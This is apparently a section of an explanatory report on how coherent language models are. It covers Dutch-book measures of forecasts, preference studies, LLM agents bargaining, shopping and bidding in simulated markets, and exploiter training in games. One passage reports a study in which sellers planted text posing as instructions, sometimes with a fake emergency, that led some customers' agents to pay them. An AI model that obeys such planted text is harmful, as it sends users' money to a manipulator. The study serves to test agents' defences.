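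Andrews and Sarkar measure a model's incoherence by the best Dutch book against its stated probabilities. In one of their examples, the model gives a stock a 0.4000 chance of falling slightly the next day, a 0.3833 chance of rising slightly, and a 0.8167 chance of doing one or the other, where "slightly" means by less than one standard deviation of its recent daily returns. The first two chances add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of them and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event gains about 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

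For any set of questions, the best guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it (negative if the bettor sells). Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, so the formula finds the bets that maximize the bettor's worst-case profit, using at most one ticket in total. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints, gives the exact answer without any information about what the stock later did.

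Andrews and Sarkar showed each of fifteen models 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked 14 questions about the next day, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They asked each question in a fresh session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Later models were not always more coherent, since GPT-OSS-120B did better than much newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

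Most of the further tests used GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days, even when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions the same. It also grew when they added an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The worst of these remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Across five attempts, 95% of the answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause. When the model answered all 14 questions in one session, the incoherence nearly vanished.

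Although nobody could collect these profits, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. General competence may explain most of this, though incoherence also directly reduces accuracy to some extent. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Alan's credences of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.41 if all whales are mammals and 0.61 if they aren't. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, score 0.405 and 0.605, which is more accurate in both cases. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) extends a known theorem to show that this kind of correction improves accuracy whatever happens.

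So a developer who trains a model to make accurate forecasts also discourages incoherence, even if no one bets against it. But the incentive is weak. Alan's correction improves his score by only 0.005, and the fifteen models differed about a hundredfold in incoherence but by only about a tenth in accuracy.

### Other estimates of what a bettor could take

Paleka and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), used a different imaginary market. An automated dealer opens with the model's probabilities as its prices and raises a price as people buy. A set of forecasts fails if a trader can lock in a profit of at least $0.01 when the dealer puts up a standard subsidy of $1. Alan would narrowly fail, at about $0.0102. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.11, the same excess of 0.10 would cost the dealer nearly six times as much, because errors near certainty cost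 more in this market. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper proposed repairs in 2025 for models that are open to Dutch books and money pumps.

An agent's beliefs can also conflict over time. Suppose an agent's credence in rain on Saturday is 0.6. Tomorrow it will see a forecast that it thinks is equally likely to be good or bad, and its credence will move to 0.2 if the forecast is good and 0.8 if it is bad. Its expected credence tomorrow is therefore 0.5, not 0.6. A bookie sells the agent a ticket that pays £1 if it rains on Saturday, for £0.60. He also pays the agent £0.50 for a promise to give him, tomorrow, whatever amount it then thinks the ticket is worth. The next day he collects that amount and uses it to buy back the ticket. Whatever the forecast, the agent has lost £0.10 and no longer has the ticket.

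Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated the most a bookie could take this way from an agent that must always be able to cover its debts. The limit is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, where D is the gap between what the agent predicts now and what it expects to predict later. With a gap of 0.1, that is about 9%.

Reason and colleagues also looked at the harm incoherence does when there is no bookie. Researchers have several formulas for choosing which data to collect next, and these formulas agree if the model is coherent. For every approximate statistical model in the study, the formulas often chose different data. The harm from a disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were, so a small inconsistency could lead to a bad choice and a large one could do almost no harm.

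### Separate conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked language models forecasting questions about politics, technology and other public events, and compared answers from separate chats with answers from a single chat. They checked whether the models gave the same event the same probability under two descriptions, gave complete sets of alternatives probabilities that added up to 1, and rated a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one it included. In separate chats, the models broke these rules more than half the time in almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

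In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models will always be prone to contradicting themselves across separate prompts. They work by predicting the next word, which can produce contradictions even if the predictions are coherent. For example, a model might have a 0.4 chance of answering "yes" when asked if Stewball will win a race, a 0.4 chance when asked if Molly will, and a 0.8 chance when asked if one of them will. If it always gives its likeliest answer, it will answer that Stewball won't win, that Molly won't win, and that one of them will.

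The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a model is equally likely to rank three drinks as coffee, tea, juice; as tea, juice, coffee; or as juice, coffee, tea. Coffee ranks above tea in two of the three rankings, tea above juice in two, and juice above coffee in two, so a model that gives its most likely answer to each separate question will have cyclic preferences. Goldstein's argument assumes that the model is uncertain about the answers, and he grants that a single conversation may avoid the problem, since the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues.

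Dragonevskiy traces part of the problem to training on text by people who disagree. If two equally common authors write in different styles, and one believes a claim that the other denies, the model learns that a question in the believer's style is usually followed by "yes" and a question in the denier's style by "no". If it gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other, a bettor can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for £0.30 and sell it back for £0.70. More text of the same kind won't help, because each answer correctly predicts what people write in that style. But a user's choice of words is usually no evidence about whether the claim is true.

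An exploiter who wants contradictory answers from a model therefore has a reason to open several conversations and vary the wording. Most users ask a question once and never see the contradiction.

### More consistent choices at larger scale

Better-known evidence about coherence concerns preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the events in pairs, in both orders, and asked which the model preferred. They then looked for an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each event that would predict the choices:

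P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. A good fit means that the model chooses roughly as if it had one consistent ranking and some random error.

The fit improved steadily with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random triples of events for cyclic preferences. An agent that tossed a coin for every choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected-utility theory requires. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

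Nobody ran money pumps on these models, so the result counts against the view that only exploiters make agents coherent. Small and large models learn from much the same kind of text, so even if they inherited some consistency from human writers whom exploiters had already taught, that wouldn't explain why the large ones are more consistent. A simpler explanation is that larger models learn a broadly shared ranking more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another more closely, and suspected that overlapping training text was the reason.

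Random triples are also an easy test of coherence, because many include things as different as a nuclear war and a parrot, which any sensible ranking would place far apart. Mr. S.'s cycle, by contrast, arose among three similar jobs.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and confirmed the broad pattern. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. Model size made little difference, with a 9-billion-parameter model reaching 93.6% and the best model 95.6%. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, so a consistent ranking on a questionnaire may not guide what a model does.

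### Where the consistency breaks down

If someone prefers a weekend away to a good dinner, she should also prefer a better weekend away to the same dinner. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences follow this pattern. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. Then they had models compare all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, and checked whether a model ever chose a better version over the same unrelated outcome less often than a worse one. On average, the models passed 59.5% of these tests, although they almost always ranked the seven versions correctly when comparing them with one another. A model that fails may prefer A to B, an improved A to A, and B to the improved A, and an exploiter could use that cycle.

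Coherence did not rise with size among the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it did rise when the model reasoned before answering:

| GPT-5.4 version | Tests passed without reasoning | Tests passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but a model that ignores the improvements and always gives the same answer still passes.

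Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. They had five models make the same choices with no particular task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed a great deal. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least, so greater capability did not bring greater stability here. If an agent that spends a user's money behaves like this, a seller could profit by choosing the framing.

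In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found a milder version of the same weakness in choices between investments. The twelve models they tested gave almost perfectly transitive rankings of the investments. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse, altered how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. This changes the model's choice only when the two are nearly tied.

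Language models also price things inconsistently, as did the people who chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares the values that models put on two items separately with the compensation they name for accepting one instead of the other. These figures would agree if a model had a single stable utility function, but the paper reports that they don't.

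Mazeika and colleagues found that one exploitable pattern, hyperbolic discounting of future money, even fits larger models better than smaller ones. GPT-4o discounts this way, as people tend to. Suppose a model divides a sum due in n months by 1 + 0.1n. It values $1,400 in five months at $933, so it would rather have $1,000 now. But if both payments are a year further away, it values the $1,400 at $519 and the $1,000 at $455, so it prefers to wait. If it applies the same rule afresh a year later, it will change its mind, and a trader could charge it for switching both times. Mazeika and colleagues only offered choices between money now and money later, so they didn't test whether a model would switch.

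Models have therefore become fairly consistent about large differences without exploiters, but they remain inconsistent about exchange rates, wording and close choices. An exploiter would look for these weaknesses, so their survival fits the view that some incoherence lasts until somebody looks for it. Reasoning also reduces some incoherence without an exploiter. Filbry and colleagues found that models updated their beliefs badly when they answered at once, but came close to the correct probabilities in simple problems when they reasoned first. In harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to write and run code to come close.

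### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tested a training penalty close to the one Andrews proposed, using small models. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions. In some runs, he also penalized it by the profit of an imaginary bettor who could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats. In the first experiment, two of the four runs with the bettor failed because the model learned to avoid the penalty by giving everything a probability of about 0.5, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

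Dragonevskiy then added a score for accuracy, which stopped most of these failures. He also trained a version with the accuracy score but no bettor, to see which of them made the difference. The figures are guaranteed profits per unit staked, on claims that were not in the training data:

| Training | Claim and its negation (median) | Same claim in two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
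| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Questions and accuracy score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Questions, accuracy score and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The accuracy score alone removed more than half of the conflict between claims and their negations, but none of the conflict between formats. Only the bettor reduced the format conflict, without lowering the model's accuracy on facts. This is direct evidence that an adversary can correct an inconsistency that ordinary training does not correct. But this adversary was a calculation that the developer ran during training, and nobody lost money to it. It helped by comparing two answers that the model had given separately, much as the teachers in the money-pump experiments did for people.

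The results come from models far smaller than the leading ones. The method was less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four collapsed until Dragonevskiy adjusted the penalties. The original 7-billion-parameter model was also nearly certain of almost everything, which made some of its answers look coherent.

In a further experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the fixed bettor with a small network that had to learn which bets were worth making. Half the bets were decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network began by spreading its stake about evenly and ended with 75% of it on real Dutch books, without being told which ones they were.

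## How do language-model agents fare as buyers, sellers and bidders?

Dragonevskiy's bettor played against a model's stated probabilities, so no money changed hands. Researchers have also put language-model agents into markets, where they haggle, bid and pay on behalf of a user. The agents often lose money there, but losing money in a market is not in itself a sign of incoherence. Suppose an agent pays $60 for a used bicycle when it could have paid $40. There are three kinds of explanation:

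- Less skill: the agent wanted the lowest price it could get, but the seller was the better bargainer.
- Misplaced trust: the seller falsely claimed that somebody else had offered $55, and the agent believed it.
- Inconsistent choice: two sellers offered equally good bicycles, one at $60 and one at $40, and the agent bought the one it heard about first. If the $40 offer had come first, it would have bought that one.

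Only inconsistent choices bear directly on coherence, because an agent that bargains badly or believes a lie can still have consistent preferences. But if an agent is choosing between two bicycles for a user who doesn't care which offer comes first, and its choice depends on the order, then it has no single ranking of the bicycles.

### Losing to a better bargainer

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company Anthropic ran among its own staff in December 2025. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

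Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Many items sold in more than one run, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical price. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the comparison covers only completed deals and may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

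These agents lose money because they are less skilled. A Haiku agent that sells a bicycle for $38 hasn't contradicted itself, and the buyer saves $27 without looking for any inconsistency.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured skill more systematically in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models bargained with one another and with copies of themselves over 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each seller had a secret lowest price and each buyer a secret highest price. In 400 listings the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's, so there was usually a gain to divide. In the other 200 it was lower, so any deal would lose money for at least one side and the right outcome was no deal.

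| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller | Sales below its own limit when no good deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its lowest price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price fast enough to close 95.6% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

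The last column of the table doesn't show how much the results differed between buyers. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of the cases where no good deal existed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their averages over all five buyers, 2.3% and 1.9%, are exactly a fifth of those rates, so their weakness led to practically no losing sales with the other four buyers.

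This isn't clear support for the view that weaknesses cost an agent money only when another agent sets out to exploit them, because nobody had asked o3 to search for weak sellers. All five models had the same bargaining instructions, and o3 just bargained harder than the others. The sellers also failed to hold to an explicit limit under pressure, which is a lapse of skill and doesn't show that they had conflicting preferences.

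### Arithmetic, patience and manners

Models can agree to deals that lose them money even when their opponent is no stronger. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A manufacturer makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them at $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is likely to be high or low. In the main experiment each model bargained with itself. The two sides agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and earned 95.4% of the possible joint profit, but they took about three rounds, while perfectly rational players would need 1.25 on average.

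Every agent had instructions to reject any contract that would lose it money. The three companies' strongest models never broke this rule, but their weakest ones agreed to contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations. Nearly all of these cases came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that could not reason at length before answering.

In about four cases out of five, the buyer had overestimated its revenue, which is an easy mistake to make. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 40 units and a standard deviation of 10, each unit sells for $60, and the buyer orders 40. It will sell only about 36 on average, because it can't sell more than 40 when demand is high and has unsold goods when demand is low. Its expected revenue is therefore about $2,160, not 40 × $60 = $2,400. A buyer that overlooks this will pay $2,300 for the goods, expecting a $100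 profit, and lose about $140 on average.

Stronger models didn't always get a larger share of the profit. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% when it sold to the strongest models from the other two companies, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller. The prompt stated how much value each side would lose with every round of delay, and these instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Buyers got 70.9% of the profit when sellers lost much more from delay, and 40.2% when buyers lost much more.

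*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. Every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job, in about 120,000 negotiations (Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812). Agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often, and they earned more overall in the negotiations over the lease and the job, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues. But among the negotiations that ended in a deal, friendly agents got less and domineering ones got more.

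In Project Deal, by contrast, asking for tough haggling had no detectable effect. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. The results may differ because the contestants had several rounds to improve their instructions and were competing for prizes, while Anthropic's employees made a passing request in an interview of less than ten minutes.

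### Knowing what the other side wants

An exploiter has to learn its victim's preferences. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent is told them instead. A buyer and a seller bargained over a car and nine other terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each had private weights for the terms. In some negotiations, one side also received a ranked list of what mattered most to the other. Both sides ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

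Each agent's score ran from 0, where it might as well walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. When neither side had a list of the other's priorities, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had one, the buyer's score rose to 0.719 and the seller's fell to 0.402. Knowing more about the buyer hurt the seller. Its written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it used them to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for much in return. Informed buyers averaged 0.666, hardly better than uninformed ones.

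Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name something it wanted in return before conceding anything. The share of negotiations between informed agents that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the contracts were no more efficient.

Giving an ordinary model a list of someone's preferences doesn't turn it into an exploiter. Even when an incoherent agent's preferences are easy to discover, few of the agents it meets may know how to exploit them. This result may not hold for stronger models, and o3 did well without a list.

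### Believing false claims

Lying to an agent takes much less skill. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays.

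An order that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants a particular meal with outdoor seating, and the average price is $20. An agent that pays $18 for the right meal with the seating gains $22 for its customer, while one that pays $15 for the same meal without the seating loses $15. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

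When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best matches at the start, several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search they did worse, though the leading models still beat an agent that bought the cheapest matching meal without checking the extras. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. These losses come mainly from poor searching, so they reflect a lack of skill.

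Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. They compared an honest description with five dishonest ones:

- invented awards and certificates
- made-up reviews and customer numbers
- false warnings about the competition
- text that posed as an instruction to the customer's agent
- a stronger version of the same trick, which added a fake emergency

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely immune to manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the fake emergency in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that posed as a source of instructions. The two small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or reviews.

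Misplaced trust explains all of these losses. A customer's agent that prefers award-winning restaurants and believes in a fake award is choosing consistently, but from a false belief. An agent that obeys a disguised instruction also holds a false belief, that its user or operator wrote the text. Gustafsson's rule that the exploiter in a money pump must not know more than its victim would exclude all these cases.

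Coherence wouldn't protect an agent from sellers who lie. An agent that gives a 95% chance to any claim on a menu will lose money to them even if its credences satisfy all the laws of probability. These sellers also don't need to know anything about the agent, because they can show the same text to every customer. They are therefore likely to be much more common than exploiters who look for inconsistent preferences.

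### The order of offers

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order in which businesses made their offers mattered. Every model that completed purchases chose the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Microsoft's summary, also titled *Magentic Marketplace*, gives first-offer rates of 100% for GPT-4o, 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for GPT-OSS-20B. These figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each model may have made only about fifteen choices, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

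Taking the first offer is not clearly incoherent. If all three offers are equally good, taking the first leaves the user no worse off and breaks no axiom, because an indifferent agent may choose any of them. Buying early can also be sensible when waiting has serious drawbacks, though it has few in a market where replies arrive within seconds. The user loses out when a better offer is on its way, and the habit is inconsistent if the agent would have chosen that offer had it arrived first. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settle for the first acceptable offer without really comparing the offers.

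The business that answers fastest gains from this habit. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food. Any business that tried answering faster would see its sales rise, even if it knew nothing about the habit and wasn't looking for an inconsistency.

In the car negotiations, the final price followed the first price either side mentioned much more closely than it followed how much the buyer or seller cared about price. A first offer can carry information about what the other side will accept, so an agent has some reason to consider it. But two agents with the same preferences shouldn't reach very different prices just because one conversation started with a higher number.

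### Where a product sits on the page

The best evidence of inconsistent choice comes from shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one for a typical person, and randomised the positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose it in the middle of the top row.

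The formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to these choices puts a price on the top row. For Claude, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and its price subtracts 1.623 × ln(price). The top row therefore makes up for a higher price as long as

1.623 × ln(price in top row / price in bottom row) < 1.224,

which means that the ratio of the two prices is below about 2.1. If Claude is choosing between a $20 lamp in the bottom row and a similar lamp in the top row, the second could cost about $42 and be equally likely to be chosen. For GPT-4.1 the ratio is about 1.9, and for Gemini it is about 1.2.

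The formula comes from choices among different products, and it probably exaggerates what a seller could get away with when products are identical. In another test, eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one only about 9% of the time. Older models missed small discounts much more often, but mistakes were far less common with a 10% discount. Small differences in ratings were harder, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed a listing rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest 28.7% of the time. So position matters most when products are hard to compare, just as the models in the questionnaire studies were least consistent about close choices.

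The models' preference for the top row hardly shrank when Allouah and colleagues told them to ignore position, although a shopper might otherwise have a good reason to favour that row, since real shops may put their better products there. The effect also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data. Its strength depends on the setting, though. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias in leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when search results listed three identical businesses in different orders.

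Allouah and colleagues then tested whether a seller could profit from the models' habits. They showed a second model the page, one product's features and the market shares of all eight products, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing anything. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was buying, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the cases there was no statistically clear change, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points.

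Some of this gain may be legitimate, because a clearer description can give buyers true information they lacked. But to the extent that the new wording only presented the same facts more attractively, the buyer's choice depended on something its user had no reason to care about. The seller's model changed the text based on which products were selling, which is close to ordinary marketing and didn't require a theory of the buyer's inconsistencies.

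### Bids with a known right answer

Mistakes are easier to recognize in auctions because theory gives the right bid for a bidder who cares only about profit. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. If it is worth $30, bidding $27 matters only when the highest rival bid is between $27 and $30, where the bidder misses a profit, and bidding $33 matters only when that rival bid is between $30 and $33, where the bidder pays more than the item is worth. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so everyone should bid below their value. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum, the right bid is two-thirds of one's value.

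Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models as auction bidders in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly the right amount when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too much, as people usually do. An exploiter has little to gain from a bidder that bids too little, but a dishonest seller could plant a false rival bid to make an overbidder pay more than the item is worth to it.

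All five models also suffered from the winner's curse, which affects auctions where the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Suppose a jar holds $100 in coins and three bidders estimate its value at $80, $100 and $120. If each bids its own estimate, the most optimistic one wins. In a first-price auction it pays $120 and loses $20, while in a second-price auction it pays $100 and breaks even. Shah and colleagues likewise found that the models' curse was worse under first-price rules. The seller profits from the curse just by holding the auction. The bidders did not allow for what winning would tell them about their estimates, so these losses too reflect weaker bidding skill.

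Other errors in auctions were inconsistent choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid closer to the item's value when Shah and colleagues described a second-price auction as a clock auction, in which the price rises until bidders drop out. The rules and payoffs were the same under both descriptions, so a bidder with a single settled value for the item would have bid the same amount. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also tests whether bids depend on the description, by giving groups of three model bidders different explanations of the same auction.

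*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) describes an even plainer inconsistency. It tested small open reasoning models on choosing the best of several possible bids. Arithmetic errors caused little of the loss. Some came from the limit on how much the models could write and from the way the experimenters asked for the final answer. But the models also contradicted their own evaluations by passing over the bid that their written reasoning had found best, and they tended to choose the highest bid wherever it appeared in the list.

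The experimenters could detect this without an exploiter or even a calculator, by checking whether the model's final answer matched the numbers in its reasoning. Replacing the answers that didn't match with a calculator's choice recovered most of the loss.

### Losses that nobody notices

A loss can't lead an agent or its user to change if neither notices it. After Project Deal, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

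With so few participants, Anthropic could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But the participants were more likely than most users to notice a loss, because they could compare the results of four parallel markets. Someone whose agent sells a bicycle once, for $38, can't know that another agent would have got $65, which Anthropic learned only by selling the same bicycle several times.

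Inconsistent choices are just as hard to notice. A customer whose agent accepts the first of three offers gets a meal and never sees the other two. The agents in Bansal and colleagues' market also had no way to learn from earlier transactions. In the laboratory, people became more consistent after an experimenter charged them for a contradiction or pointed it out, but nobody does either for these customers.

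Developers might correct the agents instead, and they have removed some of the simpler errors. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models hardly ever ignored an explicit budget, colour or brand, and less often missed cheaper or better-rated products. Position biases did not fade in the same way. Between the preview and official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. If Google had been testing for this bias, it would probably have removed it rather than reversed it.

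Sellers are more likely than shoppers to notice a change like that, because a company whose staplers had been selling well from the bottom row would see its sales drop within days. A shopper who buys one stapler would see nothing odd.

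## What do opponents trained to exploit a strong player find?

The shopping and bargaining agents mostly lost money to counterparties that weren't looking for their weaknesses. Researchers who study games have built opponents that look for them deliberately. They freeze a strong player so that it can no longer learn, then train another program only to beat it, by any means the rules allow. This shows how much an agent would lose to someone who searched for its flaws, which may be very different from how it does against its usual opponents.

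### Best responses and exploitability

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, including any random choices. The best response to a strategy is whichever one earns most against it on average, if it never changes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define exploitability as how much a best response earns beyond the value of the game, which is what perfect play by both sides would give. For a game in which one side wins what the other loses,

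exploitability(s) = max over r of u(r, s) − v,

where u(r, s) is what strategy r earns on average against s, and v is what r's side earns under perfect play.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, and the loser of each round pays the winner £1. An opponent who always throws paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = £0.30 a round, because paper beats rock and loses to scissors. Always throwing rock would lose the opponent £0.10 a round and always throwing scissors £0.20, so paper is the best response. When both sides play perfectly, neither earns anything on average, so the player's exploitability is £0.30 a round. A player who throws each shape a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

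The player's preference for rock does it no harm against many opponents. The player breaks even against anyone who throws the three shapes equally often, and comes out ahead against anyone who always throws rock or always throws scissors. Like Alan with his incoherent credences, it loses only when the other party's choices take advantage of its weakness.

Researchers also use a measure called NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

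NashConv(s₁, s₂) = [max over r of u₁(r, s₂) − u₁(s₁, s₂)] + [max over r of u₂(s₁, r) − u₂(s₁, s₂)].

Two copies of the rock-lover break even against each other, but each could earn £0.30 by switching to paper. Their NashConv is the sum of these two gains, £0.60. NashConv is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

Nobody can compute a best response exactly in a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers train an exploiter and measure how much it wins. Its winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable the player is, because a better exploiter might win more. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this method to Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiter earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones, which had trained only by playing themselves. Self-play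 therefore removed much of the weakness, though it rarely removes all of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods of training agents for a two-player game, and its exploiter eventually won more than half of its games against the best agent from each method.

### Poker programs and a player who always folds

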